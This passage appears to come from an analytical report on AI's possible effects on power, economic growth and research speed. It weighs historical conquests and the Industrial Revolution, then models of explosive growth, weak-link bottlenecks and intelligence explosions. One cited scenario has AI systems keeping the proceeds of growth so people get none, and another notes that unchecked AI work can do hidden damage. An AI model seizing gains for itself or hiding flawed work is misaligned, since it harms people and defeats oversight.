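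The gap in technology may also have been larger than he suggests. Taagepera and Nemčok put the Aztecs and Incas about 3,500 years behind the Old World in forming states. That leaves Afonso as the best evidence that a modest advantage can be enough, and he took ports rather than empires. Even the American conquests were small on a world scale. By Taagepera's figures, the Aztec empire covered less than 0.2% of the world's land and the Inca empire about 1.5%. The three cases are good evidence that a weak newcomer can take over a divided region, but a conqueror of the whole world would also have to deal with every power outside that region.

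### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a much greater lead in weapons but did not use it to conquer any country. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949. During those four years, the United States could have threatened to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviet government gave up its own bomb project, but it did not. The American monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

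Some Americans wanted to use their country's nuclear lead while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war because he expected a worse war once both sides had nuclear weapons.

Historians give several reasons why the government did not follow such advice. As late as 1948 it had fewer than a hundred bombs, each far weaker than the hydrogen bombs that came later. Soviet jet fighters could have shot down many of the slow planes that carried them. American planners did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. The government also misjudged how long it had, since some planners expected the monopoly to last ten or twenty years. Killing millions of people without having been attacked would also have been hard to defend to American voters, or to the officials who had to carry it out.

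The lesson depends on which of these reasons was decisive. If the military reasons were decisive, then even being the only country with the most powerful weapon ever made was not enough to dominate a large country, because building and delivering hundreds of bombs took much longer than inventing the bomb. If it was the moral and political reasons, the United States may have had the power to dominate and chosen not to use it, and a more ruthless government might have chosen differently. The monopoly therefore suggests that a lead does not automatically become control, but it is weaker evidence that a lead never could.

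### How large the industrial revolution was

The standard for the claim about size is the Industrial Revolution, which nobody planned. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives the figures behind his six measures of well-being and power. Before industry, world life expectancy varied by perhaps five years, mostly between 25 and 30. By 2000, its highest level was about 36 years above the pre-industrial high. Income per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then rose to $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. For nearly all of history, nearly everyone had lived in extreme poverty. In 1800, fewer than 1% of people lived in a democracy.

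For the other two measures, energy and the capacity to make war, Muehlhauser used estimates that the historian Ian Morris published in 2013. Morris (2010) had already set out estimates of both, and how he made them, in *Social Development*. Morris counted all the energy that people obtained as food, fuel and raw materials. He defined war-making capacity as the destructive power of a society's armed forces, including their numbers, weapons, speed and supplies. He gave the United States of 2000 a score of 250 and worked backwards. His 2010 estimates for the most developed part of the West were:

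| Year | Energy per person per day (kilocalories) | War-making capacity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,000 | 0.12 |
| 1500 | 27,000 | 0.13 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 0.5 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 5 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 250 |

On these figures, people in the leading Western region used about as much energy in 1500 as under the Roman Empire, or slightly less. Between 1800 and 2000 their energy use rose sixfold and their war-making capacity 500-fold. Morris called the military scores guesses and thought the score for 1900 could just as well be half as large. Halving it would hardly change the overall pattern. Between 1942 and 1945 one American air force dropped 700,000 tons of explosives on Germany. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with the force of at least 50 million tons.

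Wars and plagues barely show on Muehlhauser's charts beside the industrial revolution, because the world recovered from them. He estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people between 1345 and 1353, and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5%. The First World War killed about 0.8% and the Second about 2.9%. Life expectancy returned to roughly its old level after each plague, and the Second World War is only a small kink in the rising line of world population. The gains after the industrial revolution kept adding up for two centuries. Part of the contrast comes from the scale of the charts, since an axis that reaches $6,539 flattens every change between $90 and $200. But the sharp turn in the nineteenth century also appears on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal percentage changes equal height.

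Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused most of the change, but thinks this assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. His measures also cannot show whether a war or other disaster prevented an earlier industrial revolution, because they would have stayed flat either way. He doubts that this happened, since the ancient Greeks had a working steam engine and some experimental science and still did not industrialise.

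A change for the worse could in principle be just as large. Muehlhauser would start to worry seriously about such a change if an event killed 15% of the world's people, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. He adds that worldwide authoritarian rule might do as much damage with far fewer deaths.

### What the averages hide

A world average can rise while many people's lives get worse. In England, the first country to industrialise, higher incomes did not necessarily bring workers better health or shorter hours, according to a London School of Economics article (LSE 2022). Morris notes that real wages in north-western Europe probably fell between 1750 and 1800 and grew only slowly until 1830, because the new economic elites took and reinvested most of the gains. A weaver who started work in 1780 might have died before benefiting from industrialisation.

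Averages also hide differences between places. Life expectancy began to rise in the early industrial countries in the nineteenth century, but much later in India and China. Morris's figures cover only the most developed regions of the West and East, so a curve for the whole world would probably be less steep. Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity to represent people's power to do things with technology, but that capacity also allowed industrial countries to conquer others, and better European rifles gave people in the colonies no more power.

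Some things are missing from the historical data because nobody measured them. Muehlhauser found no long-run figures for happiness or the strength of people's relationships, and he gave up trying to estimate how many people were enslaved. There is even less data on the agricultural revolution. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably when people took up farming, because more of them came to live under strict hierarchies or in slavery. One of the two changes he compares AI to may therefore have made life worse for thousands of years, so saying that AI's effects would be as large as the agricultural revolution's doesn't imply that they would be good.

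### What limited past conquerors

Industrial weapons did not produce a world ruler, because conquerors met obstacles that more destructive weapons could not remove. Morris estimates that Western war-making capacity grew fiftyfold in the twentieth century, yet the area of the largest state fell from 35.5 million square kilometres (the British Empire) to 17.1 million (Russia).

Conquerors and revolutionaries depended on soldiers to fight, officials to hand over taxes and farmers to keep working, and all of them could refuse. The early Islamic Caliphate controlled 11.1 million square kilometres in 750. A century later, by Taagepera's figures, the caliph was still the formal overlord of 9.5 million but controlled only 4.6 million. By 900 the caliph controlled 1 million. Other rulers tried to prevent this kind of loss. Chinese emperors divided authority over each province among three officials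 who watched one another, and many rulers moved their governors around often.

Modern armies still have this problem. Morris put the West's war-making capacity in 2000 at about twenty times East Asia's, but the United States and its allies then struggled against poorly equipped enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan. Better weapons had transformed battles between armies but done much less to help an army occupy a country it had defeated. Morris adds that bad strategy may explain the difficulties at least as well. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines might depend less on people's consent, which is one reason some people expect AI to give its holder more control than any conqueror had.

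Rulers also died, and their heirs and generals fought over what they left. Timur, who built an empire in Central Asia, held 4.4 million square kilometres when he died in 1405, and his successors lost more than a third of it within ten years. The Mongols, by contrast, kept expanding for decades after Genghis Khan died in 1227, but rivalry among his descendants eventually broke the empire apart.

Distance made every form of control harder, because a governor could rebel weeks before the capital heard of it. Persian kings sped up their messages with relay stations, and around their time the largest states became several times bigger than any before. The telegraph later helped hold together empires that spanned oceans. Faster messages allowed larger empires, but the median duration Taagepera found for large states stayed the same.

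Finally, rivals copied whatever had given the conqueror an advantage. Light cavalry took about 400 years to spread from the Middle East to China, where the state of Qin used it to defeat its neighbours. Japan moved much faster after Western warships arrived in 1853. Between 1880 and 1900 it increased its army from 71,000 to 234,000 soldiers and its navy from 15,000 to 187,000 tons, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, matched the American atomic bomb in four years. These cases suggest that a modern conqueror would need to turn a lead into control quickly or stop rivals from catching up, though three cases are too few to prove that copying always gets faster.

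### The cases compared

The agricultural and industrial revolutions altered human life the most, and they are also the ones that nobody controlled. In the table, the durations of the Mongol and British empires are the number of years each was larger than half its maximum size.

| Case | Size | Breadth | Speed | Control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol Empire | 18% of the world's land | War, tribute and trade across Eurasia | About a century to its peak | One dynasty, with a loose hold on much of the land | About 85 years |
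| British Empire | 27% of the land, 23% of the people | Government, trade and language | About three centuries to its peak | Direct rule in some places, local rulers in others, with strong rivals outside | About a century |
| Cortés in Mexico | Less than 0.2% of the land | Government, religion and health | Two years | Spanish rule, at first largely through local elites | Until the 1820s |
| Pizarro in Peru | About 1.5% of the land | Government, religion and health | Months to capture the emperor, forty years to complete control | Puppet rulers, then Spanish rule | Until the 1820s |
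| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | A chain of ports | Mainly trade | About seven years | Ports and sea routes, not the empires inland | Malacca until 1641, Goa until 1961 |
| American nuclear monopoly | Sole possession of the atomic bomb | War and diplomacy | Immediate after the first test | None over the Soviet Union | Four years |
| Black Death | About 9.7% of the world's people died | Health, work and population | Eight years | None | No lasting change in the long-run measures |
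| The two world wars | About 0.8% and 2.9% of the world's people died | Politics, borders and industry | Four and six years | Victors occupied some of the losers | New borders and alliances, but little change in the long-run measures |
| Agricultural revolution | Very large, but with few measurements | Nearly every part of life | Thousands of years | None | Never reversed |
| Industrial revolution | Income per person up more than thirtyfold by 2000 | Nearly every part of life | About 70 years in Britain, two centuries for the gains worldwide | None | Still continuing |

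## How to estimate the effect on economic growth

An economy growing at 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, would become ten times as large in about nine years. No large country has sustained growth close to that rate. Even China never sustained more than 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, as Davidson points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). People who expect explosive growth from AI therefore have to explain why growth would speed up so much, and most point to a feedback loop between output, workers and ideas.

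### How growth could feed on itself

An economy produces things with labour and with capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. It can spend part of its output on more capital, but this alone does not keep growth going for long, because an extra machine adds little if nobody is free to run it. In Davidson's example, giving people more laptops would make them more productive at first, but once everyone had enough, another laptop would add nothing.

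AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. A firm could spend its profits on machines, AI systems to run them, and robots for the physical tasks. These would produce more, and the firm could then buy more of them. An owner who built a second factory with the same equipment and AI workforce as the first would get twice the output.

Some of the AI workers would do research, so there would be more ideas too. Many factories can use the same solar panel design at once, though each needs its own machines. An economy that doubled its machines and workers would therefore double its output with existing designs, and more than double it with better ones. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The economy then uses the extra output to add still more machines and AI workers, and its growth rate rises.

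Human labour once grew in a similar way. For most of history, more food allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas, including ideas about how to grow food. Davidson uses this loop to explain why the growth of gross world product sped up. The annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

The loop weakened from about 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer and better educated but no longer led to more people. Countries trained a larger share of their people as researchers, but new ideas became harder to find. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year. If firms could buy AI workers as they buy machines, labour would grow with output again, as it did before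 1880.

### A formula for accelerating growth

In the simplest version of the loop, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. Output after t years is then:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 - k Y0 t)

Y0 is output at the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output. If Y0 is 100 and k is 0.0003, growth starts at 0.0003 × 100 = 0.03, or 3% a year.

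| Year | Output | Yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 143 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 250 | 7.5% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 300% |

In year 30 the bottom of the fraction is 1 - 0.9 = 0.1, so output is 1,000, ten times its starting level. With steady growth of 3% a year, it would have reached about 243. The first doubling takes almost 17 years, the second about 8, and the third about 4. Growth in the first two decades is no faster than many countries have achieved, and most of the increase comes in the last few years.

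*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a more general rule, where the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to some power c. The growth rate is constant if c is 1 and rises as output grows if c is greater than 1. The formula here is the case where c is 2.

After 33⅓ years, the formula's denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite. No real economy could get there, because infinite output would take infinite energy and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use, and that the world's built-up area could expand by a factor of somewhat less than a hundred. If land use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would fill even a hundred times today's built-up area in less than 18 years.

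Davidson answers that every model applies only within limits, and that a model that fails near infinity can still be useful for earlier years. This is fair, but the formula does not show where the limit lies. An economy could stop following the curve in year 15, when growth had reached only about 5.5%.

### Davidson's case in 2021

Tom Davidson published his report for Open Philanthropy in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made language models widely known. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50% chance by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100, of AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such high estimates, and he concluded that it did not.

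Part of Davidson's evidence was the long record of accelerating growth. His colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth was 2043. But models of this kind implied that the world economy should already have been growing by about 7% a year, roughly twice the true rate. When Davidson adjusted for this, the predicted date moved about 40 years later. He also accepted that such a curve is a poor guide to the period after 1880, because it assumes that more output still leads to more people.

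He therefore put more weight on the mechanism. If larger populations produce more ideas, places with more people should have advanced faster. The economist Michael Kremer had compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a very small sample, and the ancient population figures are uncertain. Roodman's own model could not account for how suddenly growth rose around the industrial revolution, which suggests that something besides population changed then.

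Davidson also reported evidence against his conclusion. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. The organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century data and did not ask about AI. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Davidson took Nordhaus's results as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not after 2050.

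Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives his lower bound of 10% for explosive growth by 2100. His actual estimate was about 30%, which was not conditional on advanced AI, though Erdil and Besiroglu later described it that way. He also thought stagnation quite plausible, because a world with fewer young people and no AI to do research would find new ideas more and more slowly.

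### Three arguments for and nine against

Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research institute Epoch AI, made the case in more detail two years later. They counted growth as explosive only if gross world product rose 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a recovery from a disaster would not qualify.

They argued that increasing returns would survive even though ideas are getting harder to find. In estimates for the American economy, doubling research resources eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. If doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by 60%, doubling research resources as well would double output (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). Any gain above 60% from the extra machines and AI workers would make growth accelerate. Copying every factory and its workforce perfectly should raise output by 100%, so the argument has room for some error.

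Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate of the human brain's computing power and 2023 hardware prices to calculate that an AI that did one person's work would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country, would grow by more than 30% a year. But the brain estimate could easily be ten times too low, and at $150,000 per AI worker explosive growth looked unlikely. The $15,000 also excludes robot bodies, and one industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. But computing hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years.

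Their remaining argument is that AI could cause a single jump in output. If AI took over most tasks within about a decade, output could rise so much in that time that growth would be explosive, even if growth slowed afterwards. They trusted this argument least, because the same rise could be spread over many decades.

They weighed these against nine objections: regulation, shortages of land, energy or capital, slow automation of the hardest tasks, AI that people could not trust to work alone, research proving harder than expected, faulty statistics, customers who prefer human service, the record of past technologies, and the limits of physics. They judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

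The record of past technologies deserves more attention than Erdil and Besiroglu gave it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones, an economist at Stanford University, notes that American growth per person has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, computers and the internet. Those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that no earlier invention turned labour into something an economy could simply buy more of. That difference is real, but it applies only to AI that can do nearly everything workers do, and an AI that did half of their work would be much more like electricity.

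Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all human work. They thought it unreasonable to put the chance below 20% on the same condition. Nine objections that are each unlikely to be right could still add up to a high chance that at least one of them prevents explosive growth. But they expected the objections to be correlated, because if very capable AI could find ways around one bottleneck, it could probably find ways around others.

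### Assistive and autonomous AI

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, RAND, 2025) shows how much AI's effect on growth depends on whether it replaces workers or only helps them. It compares two scenarios. In the "Tool World", AI helps people work and do research but never does either alone. In the "Agent World", AI systems do both on their own, and firms can make more of them by buying computers. Sytsma ran a model of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 1,000 times, each time with different values for the uncertain quantities.

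| | Average growth of GDP per year | Median growth of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. By 2045, it was on average about 3.6 times as large in Agent World as in Tool World. A few runs with enormous growth raise this average. An economy that grew at the median rate of 4.6% for twenty years would be only about 65% larger than one that grew at 2%.

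Sytsma does not present these worlds as predictions. He assumes that AI is safe, that firms adopt it without friction, and that an AI agent can do any worker's job at least as well. Even with these assumptions, typical growth in Agent World stayed far below 30% a year, because building enough computers takes time. The results depended most on the share of output that society spent on computers and on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power could support. Nobody knows the second number, so Sytsma varied it by a factor of a thousand. The gains were largest in runs where AI agents made up more than 90% of researchers, and small when half the researchers were human.

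### Weak links

The main objection to predictions of explosive growth is that AI might do most tasks but leave a few that hold everything else back, just as an airline with free aircraft and fuel would still need somewhere to land. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put this objection into a growth model, and Charles Jones has since developed it under the name "weak links".

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is zero, no substitution is possible. For example, extra car bodies can't make up for missing steering wheels. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that even an infinite amount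 of one cannot replace another.

Suppose a workshop makes 100 products a month, and each product goes through two equally long stages, one after the other. If AI makes one stage ten times as fast, each product takes 55% of the time it used to, and output rises to about 182. If that stage becomes a hundred times as fast, output rises to 198. Output cannot go above 200 even if the stage takes no time, because the other stage still takes as long as before. An economy behaves this way when the elasticity is 0.5, so making half of its tasks infinitely productive only doubles output.

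Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 - s))^(σ / (1 - σ))

Here σ is the elasticity. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the result is 2¹ = 2. This assumes that nothing else changes, but workers whose tasks AI had taken over could move to the remaining tasks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simple model, that would put twice as many people on each remaining task and so double output again.

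| Elasticity of substitution | Output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |

A real economy would fall somewhere between the two columns, because some inputs can move to other work, as when a translator retrains as a nurse, while others, such as printing presses, cannot. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the lowest figure, citing Jones's illustration that AI could take over half of the economy's inputs and raise GDP by just 19%. The formula gives that result for an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same AI would raise output eightfold.

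The dispute between Jones and the optimists therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is hard to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the American economy and think that only values below about a third would prevent a massive rise in output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the published estimates, which measure how easily capital replaces labour and so include the effect of automation itself. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as they became cheaper. This is good evidence that the elasticity has been below 1, but it does not show whether it is 0.3 or 0.6.

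### The newest models

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They looked at total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of capital and labour used. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which have improved at least three percentage points a year faster. They used an AI research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic.

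They then ran the model forward under two assumptions about AI. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would otherwise have been. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Jones, one of the leading skeptics of a sudden explosion in growth, gave a newer figure for the fast case of 13% by 2040, which is faster than any large economy has ever sustained.

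Other recent models differ mainly in which input limits growth. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, human thinking is the bottleneck as long as AI is only a tool. If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, workers crowd into the remaining tasks and earn high wages. Once AI can do everything, growth probably accelerates, but physical capital becomes the new bottleneck and wages make up a shrinking share of income. In another scenario, growth accelerates but the AI systems keep the proceeds, so people get none of the benefit.

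*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking is the bottleneck on growth, because AI agents may produce work far faster than people can verify it. Unchecked work can look valuable in economic statistics while doing hidden damage. The paper also summarises a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does every task that growth depends on, and output then grows in proportion to computing power. Such an economy would grow as fast as it could build chips and power stations, which might be fast but not necessarily explosive.

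Few of these models rule out explosive growth altogether. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive even with bottlenecks, if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that Davidson has since set out how demanding the conditions are for automated AI research to produce explosive growth. The models' results depend on assumptions about machines, and the models cannot show whether anyone will build machines that meet them.

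### Could AI do the remaining tasks too?

The weak-links objection applies only while some tasks still need people, and machines may eventually do those too. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode if machines could do every task, but they expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

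*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Jones, predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The elasticity would then hardly matter, because human labour would no longer be the weak link, though energy might be. With robots that can do general work by the end of this decade, the blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

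Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that when tasks depend on one another, automating the last few raises output far more than automating the first few, because fewer bottlenecks remain. Growth could therefore look ordinary until AI could do almost everything, and then rise very steeply. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks.

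Whether the last tasks are automated soon depends largely on robots, and AI has advanced much less in physical work than in mathematics and programming. Robots still fail at many routine tasks, as LeCun noted. Jones's example of slow progress is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. The race showed that a car could drive itself across a desert, but replacing taxi drivers also required reliability in traffic, an affordable vehicle and permission to use the roads.

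Bayesian Investor argues that robots now learn well enough, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering and a lot of training. The post cites two research projects on robot dexterity, which are evidence that robot hands can learn delicate work. It also cites the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete. This is much weaker evidence, because an AI agent can retry a failed program within seconds, but a robot can't simply try again after dropping a patient. The forecast for 2030 may still come true, but little of the evidence for it comes from robots doing paid work.

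To remove a weak link, a robot would have to cost less than the worker it replaced, work in unfamiliar buildings and around unfamiliar people, and fail so rarely that nobody had to stand beside it. Succeeding in a demonstration would not be enough. If a robot could finish the electrical work in only nine houses out of ten, electricians would still have to do the tenth.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

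Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024, covering the following ten years. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would leave the economy about 1% more productive after a decade. Sytsma gives Acemoglu's estimate as 0.10 to 0.16 points in a comparison with GDP growth. GDP can rise faster than productivity when firms also buy more equipment. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over a decade, which is still far below explosive growth.

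Acemoglu's figure is low because he assumes that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that AI will save less on complex tasks, which depend on context, than it has saved on the fairly easy ones researchers have measured. *Bridging Distant Ideas* includes both assumptions in its summary of this literature.

Later progress has weakened the assumption about complex tasks the most. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, or write most of the code at the company that built it, is no longer limited to easy work. But a person or another program can check whether a proof or a program is right. There is no such check for most complex work, such as deciding whom to promote or when to stop a patient's treatment, and Acemoglu's assumption is still reasonable there.

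The assumption about profitable automation has held up better, because it concerns costs as well as ability. An AI system may be able to do an accountant's job, but the firm has to pay for the system, connect it to the firm's records and correct the system's mistakes. Cheaper and more reliable systems would raise the share of tasks worth automating, though firms can be slow to adopt even a profitable technology.

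Acemoglu and Davidson could both be right, since Acemoglu was forecasting a decade and Davidson the rest of the century. Ten years of modest growth would support Acemoglu's estimate but would be weak evidence about what comes later. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, the economy grows at almost the same rate for the first 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything or some tasks will always need people.

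## How to estimate the effect on research and invention

The loop between output, workers and ideas could run fastest in AI research, because a company can use a better AI system to design the next one without first building a factory. Good expected this to end in an intelligence explosion, but his argument didn't account for the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. In that case, progress speeds up only if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

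### The condition for an intelligence explosion

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code for training and running AI, because new chips take years to design and manufacture. The group includes academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

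Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched the best human researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, one company's existing computers could do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

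If software became twice as efficient, the same computers could run twice as many AI researchers. How soon they would achieve the next doubling depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. To double efficiency once more, researchers must multiply the cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). But there are now twice as many of them, so they need only half the time for a given amount of work. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

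2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r - 1)

Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | About 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | About 4.4 years |

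Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that any number of them add up to less than five years, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency within that time. As with the formula for output, real progress would have to diverge from the prediction before then.

### What r might be

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency in three fields: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% range is about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. In the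 other two fields, the ranges start below it, at about 0.7 and 0.4. If r were 0.4, the second doubling in the example would take almost three years.

Chan and colleagues calculate from the central estimates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. Their equation also includes a term for how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time, and the value they use implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists usually assume it less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled progress, and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take just under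 two years.

The data are a bigger problem than the equation. Counting papers in one field misses the ideas it borrows from others. Language models, for example, use a way of connecting neural network layers that came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power after 2022, and got an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Both methods also use data from a period when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that extra power. But the true r could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run.

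Efficiency is also only part of what people mean by intelligence. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. A model that became smarter as well as more efficient might speed up research more than the formula predicts, but nobody has a good way to measure how many additional researchers a gain in intelligence is equivalent to.

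Taken together, the estimates lean towards acceleration, but a reasonable change of method is enough to reverse the answer.

### The limits of computing power

AI researchers would need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the research input at a leading AI company. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise the total research input by only about 26%. This would divide r by three, lowering even the estimate of 1.9 to about 0.6, so the loop would fade.

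A possible reply is that more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Whether this can sustain the loop depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, the extra experiments help a great deal. If each test has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the gain disappears, and the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues think the evidence does not yet show which is true. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, but an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their discoveries depend on them.

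Even a firm limit on computing power could leave room for a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which computing power is an essential input. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That limit would rule out a runaway explosion but still allow a year's progress in about 12 days.

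### How quickly the loop could turn

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined what he calls the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. A large training run can now take three months or more, and nobody can use the model to design its successor until training has produced a usable version.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985. If AI researchers doubled the speed of their own computers in two years, they could do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. After four years, their speed would be infinite. But later generations of computers would have to be built in days, then seconds, then almost no time at all. Ord proves that in a loop made of separate steps, growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time each step takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the improvement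 in each step.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over the slow human steps, continue for a while at a high but steady percentage rate, and then level off near some limit. In the example with r at 1.5, the seventh doubling takes three months. To keep accelerating after that, researchers would have to shorten the training runs or more than double efficiency with each new system.

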